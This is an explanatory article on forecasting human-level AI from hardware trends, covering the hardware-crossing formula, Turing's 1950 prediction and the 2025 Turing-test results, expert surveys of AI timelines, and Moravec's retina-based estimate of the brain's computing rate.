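# Predicting human-level machines from hardware trends: how the forecasts are built and how they have fared

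## The argument and the quantities it uses

People who forecast human-level AI from hardware trends estimate when affordable computers will match the human brain's computing rate. They use that date as a guide to when machines will be able to do the intellectual work that people do. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) sketches the graph behind them, in which a line for the computing power that people can buy rises over the years until it meets a horizontal line for the brain.

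The argument needs only four numbers. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, lists them as the price of hardware, how fast that price falls, how much hardware it takes to do the brain's work, and how much anyone is likely to pay for it. The first two come from price records. Forecasters have to use judgement to estimate the other two, and to decide whether a machine with hardware equal to the brain's would also match human intelligence.

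### Units of computation

Forecasters usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine performs it. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

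Price-performance, the simplest input to the forecasts, is the computing rate that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys, and it depends on which machine is chosen. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, an Nvidia chip popular for AI work, cost about $10,000 in 2020 and ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is about 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost around $1 billion and ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 400 million FLOP/s per dollar. Fugaku's figure is lower partly because its price also covered technology development and everything around the chips.

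Moravec used an older measure, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Some instructions do arithmetic, but others fetch a number from memory or compare two numbers, so no fixed ratio converts MIPS to FLOP/s. Grace used a rule that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to real computers, in which millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 times MIPS raised to the power 0.89. The rule converts Moravec's 100 million MIPS for the brain to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, whereas counting each instruction as one FLOP would give 10¹⁴. Grace estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years, so an error of a factor of three shifts the forecast by only about two years.

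### The crossing formula

The argument runs in four steps.

1. The brain computes at some rate R, in FLOP/s.
2. A dollar of hardware buys a rate p, in FLOP/s per dollar.
3. Someone will spend a budget B on one machine.
4. The rate p doubles every D years. D is the doubling time.

Today the budget buys a rate of p × B. After t years it buys p × B × 2^(t/D), because t/D is the number of doublings that have gone by. Hardware matches the brain when this product equals R, and solving for t gives

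t = D × log₂(R / (p × B))

The fraction in brackets is the shortfall, which is the brain's computing speed divided by that of the machine the budget can buy now. The base-2 logarithm converts the shortfall into doublings. For example, log₂(8) is 3 because three doublings multiply a quantity by eight.

In 2020, the V100 provided 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar (p), so a household budget of $1,000 bought 10¹³ FLOP/s. If R is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a rate that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, this falls short by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, $1,000 would buy R in about 2033. A company spending $1 million would get 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times R, so the logarithm is negative and t is minus 6.6 years, which puts the date around 2013. The change in budget alone moves the date by 20 years.

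The formula also assumes that D stays constant. A forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that engineers will keep finding improvements at the same pace, through changes of technology that nobody can yet describe. This may be a modest assumption if the predicted crossing is ten years away, but a forecast of a crossing fifty years away depends almost entirely on it.

### What fifty years of doubling amounts to

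If price-performance doubles every two years, it doubles 25 times in fifty years, which multiplies it by about 34 million. A small change in the doubling time changes that factor greatly.

| Doubling time | Doublings in fifty years | Growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 22.7 | about 7 million times |
| 2 years | 25 | about 34 million times |
| 1.7 years | 29.4 | about 700 million times |

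The shortest of these is close to the recent pace for AI chips. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 1.7 years. It also gives the trend as growth of 49% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 460 million over fifty years. The difference between that figure and 700 million comes from rounding the doubling time to one decimal place.

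Such differences are less alarming when converted back into years with a logarithm. If today's affordable machine falls short of the brain by a factor of 34 million, it needs 25 doublings, which take 50 years at two years per doubling, about 55 at 2.2 and about 42 or 43 at 1.7. A hundredfold disagreement about hardware in the far future therefore changes the forecast date by only a dozen years. Reversing the calculation is a useful check on any forecast of this kind. A forecast of 50 years based on a two-year doubling time implies that the budget now buys about one 34-millionth of a brain.

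### Serial speed and total rate

People who say that computers think faster than brains may mean either serial speed or total rate. Serial speed is how quickly one step follows another. Total rate is how many steps a system completes per second, including those that happen at the same time. Suppose a thousand clerks each add one pair of numbers a minute, and a single clerk adds ten pairs a minute. The single clerk finishes a long chain of sums ten times sooner when each sum needs the previous result, but the thousand clerks together get through a hundred times as many unrelated sums in the same time.

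The brain resembles the thousand clerks. Its neurons, the cells that carry its signals, send brief electrical spikes to one another across junctions called synapses. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the average neuron. The guess is based on the cortex's energy use and on animal recordings, which are scaled down because experimenters tend to miss silent cells. AI Impacts rates both lines of evidence as fairly weak. The upper limit is firmer, because a neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to recover after each spike, which caps most neurons at somewhere between 250 and 1,000 spikes per second. A modern chip's clock, the signal that paces its operations, ticks about a billion times a second, so the chip's serial speed appears to be at least a million times higher.

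The brain makes up for its slow parts by having many of them. It has around 100 billion neurons, and AI Impacts cites counts of more than 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex alone. If each synapse passes on one signal a second, the brain handles over 10¹⁴ signals a second. A processor that completed one operation per tick would perform 10⁹ operations a second. If one signal through a synapse counts as one operation, the brain does a hundred thousand times as much as the processor, even though each of its parts works perhaps a billion times more slowly. One of the main disputes about R is how many FLOP such a signal is worth.

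AI chips have caught up by also working in parallel. Nvidia's H100 chip, which entered service in 2022, performs more than half a million multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, or about 10¹⁵ a second, according to a calculation in the comments on Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024).

Erdil disputes the idea that clock rates measure speed of thought. One clock tick lasts about a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, which is too short for a chip to complete anything useful. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, and each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near its full rate. A typical model has some 100 layers with at least two of these multiplications in each,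 and every one must wait for the one before. Two hundred multiplications take 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million ticks, so the model can produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

One engineer in the same discussion objected that this describes hardware built for economy, and that a network with a separate circuit for every connection could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon. A reply pointed out that such hardware for a network of 10¹⁵ connections would cover about two square kilometres, which light would need microseconds to cross. The engineer answered that designers would split it into many small chips. That would keep the clock fast but would not remove the delay between chips. Nobody has built such hardware, so the million-fold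 figure remains a guess. The objection does show that Erdil's 50 tokens a second reflects what buyers chose to pay for in 2024, not a physical limit.

### Ten bits per second

A more direct way to compare people with machines is to measure their output. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their simplest example is an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A reader can usually guess the next character of English from the text so far, so each character conveys only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

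The two neuroscientists found similar figures in activities that depend little on finger movements. A presenter who speaks at the recommended 160 words a minute delivers about 13 bits per second. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded takes in about 12 bits per second while memorising it, and the record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to about 18. Other figures in their survey are higher: 28 to 45 for reading English, 39 for speech across seventeen languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects at a glance. The estimate of "about ten" is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude.

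*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a task. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than behaviour gives out, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second by itself. Striking a key harder doesn't change the text, so the extra force adds no bits, and neither does the computing that went into choosing the key. A chess program that picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits, whether it examined ten positions or ten billion. Using 10 bits per second as R in the crossing formula would therefore confuse the amount of information in an answer with the computing needed to find it.

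The estimate does bear on serial speed. Zheng and Meister point out that the early stages of vision process a million signals in parallel, whereas deliberate thought proceeds one step at a time. People given two competing tasks delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. Zheng and Meister say it remains unexplained why a brain with so many parallel parts thinks serially.

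Language models in 2026 write considerably faster than people talk. In early November, most of the leading models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* produced between 50 and 140 tokens per second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94 on their highest settings. By a cautious conversion from the discussion under Erdil's post, 50 tokens is about 20 words, so these models produce 20 to 56 words a second, against 2.7 for the presenter. If bits are counted as Zheng and Meister counted them for typing, their range for reading corresponds to about 6 to 9 words a second, so the models also write roughly two to ten times as fast as people read. Celeris-1, the fastest model on the leaderboard, reached 1,581 tokens per second, more than two hundred times the pace of speech.

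These are serial speeds, since each token depends on those before it. They still overstate how quickly a model answers a question, because models like Claude Opus 5.5 first produce long stretches of reasoning. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took 627 seconds to begin its answer and about five more to write it out. A question that a person could answer in a minute may take such a model ten.

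### One fast copy or many slow ones

The owner of a machine can divide its total computing rate in different ways. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To produce the next token, the rack must move some 500 gigabytes of these numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. That transfer takes nearly the same time for several hundred users as for one, so serving extra users adds little time.

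Under Epoch AI's idealised equations, a lone user would receive about 1,150 tokens per second, while 870 users would each receive about 770. Serving 870 users therefore slows each conversation by a third but raises total output almost six-hundredfold. Beyond that point, the chips' arithmetic speed stops the total from growing, so ten times as many users would each get a tenth of the speed. When Epoch AI fitted the model to measured runs, the total fell to about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for some 11,000 simultaneous conversations at 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds in every step, which limits even a lone user of the whole rack to 200 steps per second, however much spare computing capacity the other chips have.

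Companies already sell this choice. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page, customers who pay a premium get up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model, with no change in its abilities. OpenAI's *Fast mode* page lists fast mode for its GPT-5.6 Sol model at twice the standard rate.

### What the crossing date predicts

The R in the crossing formula is a total rate, so a forecast built on it gives the year in which a stated budget will buy as many operations per second as a brain is estimated to perform. It does not give the serial speed of whatever runs on that hardware, because the same total rate could support one fast mind or many slow ones.

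The price curve deals with speed, but a computer also needs memory that can hold the data and deliver it in time. Carlsmith stresses that circuits otherwise sit idle, and recounts how the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, simulating a brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections and had to regenerate them at every step. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had already set out three separate requirements for a machine that could pass as human in conversation: enough storage, enough speed and a suitable programme.

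Matching the brain's computing rate is therefore not enough for human-level AI, although writers on the subject easily conflate the two. Zheng and Meister themselves remark in passing that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that more than computing power is needed. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

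## Fifty-year forecasts that did not come from hardware curves

Several well-known forecasts that put human-level AI about fifty years away were not based on calculations of when hardware would match the brain. The oldest is Alan Turing's. He thought a machine needed storage, speed and a suitable programme to pass as human, and he expected the programme to be the hard part. Most later forecasts of about fifty years come from polls of researchers, who seldom gave reasons for their dates.

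### Turing's forecast

Turing's forecast concerned the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in "about fifty years' time" a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ could play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten, compared with five out of ten if the interrogator could only guess.

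Turing measured storage in binary digits, or bits. His figure of 10⁹ bits equals 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he worked with, which held about 165,000 bits. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower estimates, and thought that most of the space held visual impressions and very little was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He would therefore be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, about half the contents of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits, a hundredth of that size.

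Turing worried even less about speed. The parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did. He treated this as a margin of safety and concluded that machines probably did not need to get any faster. This is the weakest step in his reasoning, because a machine with a thousandfold lead in serial speed loses that lead once it has to imitate a thousand cells at once.

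Turing gave time more weight in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. The mathematician Max Newman said that the Manchester machine would need thousands of millions of years to analyse chess completely, and Turing replied that this "time factor" involved all the real technical difficulty. But Newman's example is as much about programming as about hardware, because a computer a thousand times faster would still need millions of years, and only a different method of choosing moves would avoid the search.

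### Sixty programmers for fifty years

In 1950 Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming", and he estimated the labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that pace one person would need a million days, or more than 2,700 years, to fill a store of 10⁹ digits. Sixty people could do it in fifty years if each worked about 333 days a year:

60 workers × 50 years × 333 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 10⁹ digits

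This assumed, Turing added, that nothing went into the wastepaper basket.

Turing took the fifty years as given and calculated how many workers the job would need, so his calculation does not explain why he chose fifty. Six hundred programmers at the same pace would finish in five years. The calculation does show that he thought the scarce resource was the labour of writing the programme. He saw no shortfall in machine speed, so the crossing formula would have given a date in the past if he had applied it.

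Turing wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a programme that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If there was little enough mechanism, programmers could write it easily, and the teaching might take about as much work as a human child's education. Turing had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

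### What Turing said later

Turing repeated the forecast in a May 1951 radio talk whose transcript survives. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. That is a higher standard than fooling three interrogators in ten.

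Turing was less confident in private. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter that he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951. He wrote that a machine that matched the brain would probably need immensely more storage than anyone had, and possibly more than anyone ever would have. He added that there might be enough storage, but that people "just won't find an appropriate programme".

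By January 1952 Turing was predicting a much longer wait. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, quotes his view that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's phrase, "no questions barred". That points to 2052 or later. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000, but he did publish the 1950 forecast. The two statements are consistent if he meant a harder test on the radio than five minutes with an average interrogator. But the 1950 game did not restrict the questions either, so he may have grown more cautious.

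Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant the 1950 figures as a precise prediction. Just after them, Turing wrote that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and Gonçalves takes the 30% as a round-number version of the same expectation. Turing also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. But he wrote that the only satisfactory support for it would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

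### The five-minute test in 2025

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) did the experiment in 2025 and reported it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine in two side-by-side windows for up to five minutes and then chose which was the human. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human being questioned. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

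They tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two sets of instructions. One told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. The other added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

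| Machine | Students | Prolific volunteers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance, and both models met that standard with the persona. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person. Turing's standard was 30%. Without the persona, both models still exceeded it overall but fell just below it among the students. Turing's standard is not demanding, since ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific volunteers, partly because some interrogators thought an AI would never be so rude.

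Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new volunteers and compulsory fifteen-minute conversations. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

The forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. In an easier version of the test, where the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, people had already judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. But when interrogators could compare older language models directly with a person, they picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

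The persona is the most debatable part of the result. Gonçalves had argued before the experiment that nobody had run a genuine Turing test, because Turing wanted the machine to acquire its human failings through learning. In 1951 Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure would be "a gross form of cheating". Yet in the 1952 broadcast he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man, which Proudfoot says included posing as a foreigner. A paragraph about slang seems to be a trick of this kind. Jones and Bergen add that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without being told to.

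Passing the test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing expected. He imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but those in Jones and Bergen's 2025 study made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and GPT-4.5 could seem humanlike while falling well short of people at much intellectual work.

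The hardware turned out differently from Turing's estimates. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they fill about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the store he thought sufficient but well inside the range he quoted for the whole brain. His view of speed was less accurate. The model needs roughly two FLOP per parameter, or about 8 × 10¹¹, to produce a token. At a million operations a second, faster than any computer of 1950, one token would take nine days. A more economical programme might need far less computation, but nobody found one by 2000. Companies succeeded by training models on huge amounts of text, which is closer to Turing's idea of teaching a machine than to his idea of sixty programmers writing the programme digit by digit.

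### The 1972 poll

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll, published by the AI researcher Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. The respondents split into three camps of roughly similar size, which expected human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, or later. Almost nobody expected it in under 20. The median answer was therefore about 50 years, or around 2022.

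AI Impacts found very little about how the poll worked and could not establish whether Michie ran it himself. The respondents' reasons are not on record, so nobody can tell whether any of them considered hardware, as Moravec did when he later worked out his dates, or simply picked a round number. The poll is evidence of what specialists believed in 1972, but it does not independently support any date.

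### Surveys since 2016

A much larger survey in 2016 produced another figure close to fifty years. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance within 9 years and 50% within 45, or by 2061.

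Respondents' forecasts varied widely around the average. Those with first degrees from Asia gave even odds of human-level machines within 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America within 74. Seniority and number of citations made no detectable difference. The questionnaire separately covered how hardware and other inputs affect AI research, but respondents did not have to base their dates on these inputs.

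Grace's team put the same question to researchers again in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, almost unchanged from 2016. In the autumn of 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers brought that date forward to 2047. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 24 in seven years, although sceptics sometimes joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

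The most recent large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a similar wait for a different milestone. In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when a commercially available system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047. All these dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100.

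| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Middle estimate | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Human-level intelligence | About 2022 | About 50 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Experts on the panel | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
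| 2026 | Superforecasters | Same as the experts | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

The 2026 panel and the researchers of 2023 were different people answering different questions, so the panel was not necessarily more pessimistic. In most respects the 2026 milestone looks easier, because it excludes physical work and can be met by a machine that fails at a tenth of the tasks and costs more than a person. The same respondents would probably give earlier dates for it.

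### How wording changes the answer

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some participants when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than people. High-level machine intelligence would be able to do every task, including those that make up each occupation, so full automation should be possible no later. Yet the average forecast gave even odds of full automation only after 122 years, 77 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years, with even odds of full automation by 2116.

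*Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers two possible explanations for the respondents' answers. They may have pictured a world in which people still work as priests, for instance, even though machines could do the job better, or they may not have thought very carefully. If the first explanation is right, they answered a question about what society will permit, although the survey asked what machines could do. Either way, a researcher's answer of "45 years" is not a settled belief and depends partly on how the question was worded.

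Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which the chance of human-level machines would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and others for the chance within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both kinds of answer give points on the same probability curve. Yet the statistical analysis implies that people who named years gave waits about 29% shorter, such as 32 years instead of 45. The researchers knew of no good evidence about which form yields better forecasts, so they averaged the two.

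The 2026 figures need a different correction because their dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The expert medians for conditional chances of 50% and 75% are 2050 and 2065, and the halfway point between them puts the overall 50% date at about 2057, some seven years later than a headline of "2050" would suggest. This is a rough figure because it combines medians that may belong to different people.

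The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the milestone indirectly, by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that it had arrived. A panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise such a system should give a later date than one who considers only when the system will exist. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport, and the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, after an error involving one of them.

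## Moravec's estimate of the brain from the retina

Turing and most of the polled researchers named dates without estimating how fast the brain computes. Hans Moravec needed that estimate because he built robots, and in the early 1970s his vision programs ran far too slowly. He eventually took a part of the nervous system whose job a program could already do, counted the program's instructions, and scaled the count up to the whole brain. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

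### The calculation

The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, describes it, each fibre reports on one patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness between neighbouring points, which marks an edge, or between one moment and the next, which marks motion. He counted a million detections per image and ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. In his experience a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

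1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the brain.

Moravec's method starts from what the tissue achieves, so he did not have to know how a neuron works. Paul Hughes argued that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each cell, might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his estimate already included anything in a retinal cell that helps detect edges. That reply is sound for the retina, but it applies to the brain only if brain cells use the same machinery to about the same extent.

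The inputs are rough. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raised the estimate for one detection to "a few hundred" instructions, and called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The retina's weight is also uncertain. Carlsmith traces the brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 to a retina weighing 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier before rounding. Another source puts the retina at 0.4 grams, which cuts the ratio to about 4,000 and the brain estimate to 4 × 10¹².

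### From 10¹² to 10¹⁴

Moravec's first estimate, in 1974, was about 10¹² operations per second. He got it by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) sets out a calculation of this kind. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and silence a thousand times a second, and concluded that the brain had about a million times the power of a PDP-10, his laboratory's computer. A PDP-10 executed roughly a million instructions a second, so a million of them would execute 10¹².

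The 1976 essay also contains an early version of the vision argument. Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies a thousand simple operations to a million-point image ten times a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one of those operations, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

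Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was unconvinced. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, wanted a larger reduction. He also pointed out that by Moravec's own figures a PDP-10 should fully process an image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were the only obstacle, he should have been able to demonstrate machine vision, however slowly. Moravec could fairly have answered that nobody can perfect a program by trial and error when each trial takes nine hours. But McCarthy's objection would stand even if the brain estimate were right, because it concerns whether anyone knew what program to run.

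In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec replaced the count of switching operations with the retina calculation. He multiplied the retina's 10⁹ operations by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina and got 10¹³. For his 1998 estimate he scaled the same retinal figure by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴.

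### The choice of scaling rule

The tenfold rise between the two retina-based estimates therefore came entirely from the scaling rule. If price-performance doubles every two years, a tenfold higher estimate delays the crossing date by nearly seven years. Carlsmith compares several scaling rules, and the table applies each to Moravec's figure of 10⁹ for the retina.

| What is compared | Brain relative to retina | Resulting brain estimate, per second |
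|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

Neuron counts give a range of brain-to-retina ratios, partly because most of the retina's 100 million cells are light sensors. Leaving the sensors out of the count makes the ratio larger.

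In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec, Robin Hanson and other readers, Anders Sandberg objected to comparing the retina and brain by volume. He thought the tissues differ too much in structure, and preferred to count neurons. He said Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small, but his own brain-to-retina ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 implies that it was too large by that factor. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, since both need the same materials and metabolism. It should therefore maximize the computing in each cubic centimetre, however many cells that takes.

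Moravec's reasoning about the resources a cell uses arguably supports scaling by energy rather than volume, since a cell's metabolism uses energy. Scaling by the energy ratio would lower his estimate to 4 × 10¹², closer to his figure from the 1970s than to the one he published in 1998.

### The Deep Blue check

Moravec tested his estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the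 retina estimate.

The check works only if something other than the match fixes the efficiency, and nothing does. The match supplies one equation with two unknowns:

brain's computing rate × efficiency at chess = 3 million MIPS

Moravec's figure of one-thirtieth for Kasparov's efficiency is a fitted number, because he obtained it by dividing Deep Blue's rating by the estimate of the brain he was testing. His 1988 estimate of 10 million MIPS would have given about a third, and an estimate of a billion MIPS would have given one in 300. Either would have sounded as plausible as one-thirtieth. Elsewhere in the paper that gives one-thirtieth, he rates people's ability at general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS. By his figures that is an efficiency of less than one part in 10¹⁴, so a brain's efficiency can vary enormously from task to task.

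The match sets a minimum of 3 million MIPS for the brain only if playing as well as Kasparov takes as much computing as Deep Blue used. In that case, a lower figure would imply an efficiency above 100%, which is absurd. But Deep Blue searched nearly everything to an average depth of fourteen half-moves, and Kasparov certainly did not. A program that chose better which positions to examine could play as well with fewer instructions.

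### The memory check

Moravec's other check compares memory with speed. He observed that, throughout their history, computers had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction they could execute per second. The first electronic machines had a few thousand of each, medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had a trillion. At that ratio, one megabyte per MIPS, a computer takes about a second to run through its whole memory.

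The Macintosh illustrates the effect of changing the ratio of memory to speed. The 1984 model ran at half a MIPS with an eighth of a megabyte of memory, and users found it fast but cramped. Apple later sold an equally fast machine with four megabytes, which Moravec called intolerably slow.

Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of the brain's 100 million MIPS.

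This is better evidence than the chess match because the number of synapses does not depend on the retina calculation. Sandberg also thought that modelling experience supported one byte per synapse. But Moravec assumed that figure, introducing it with "lets say", and the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten. Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes for its connections, a hundred times Moravec's total.

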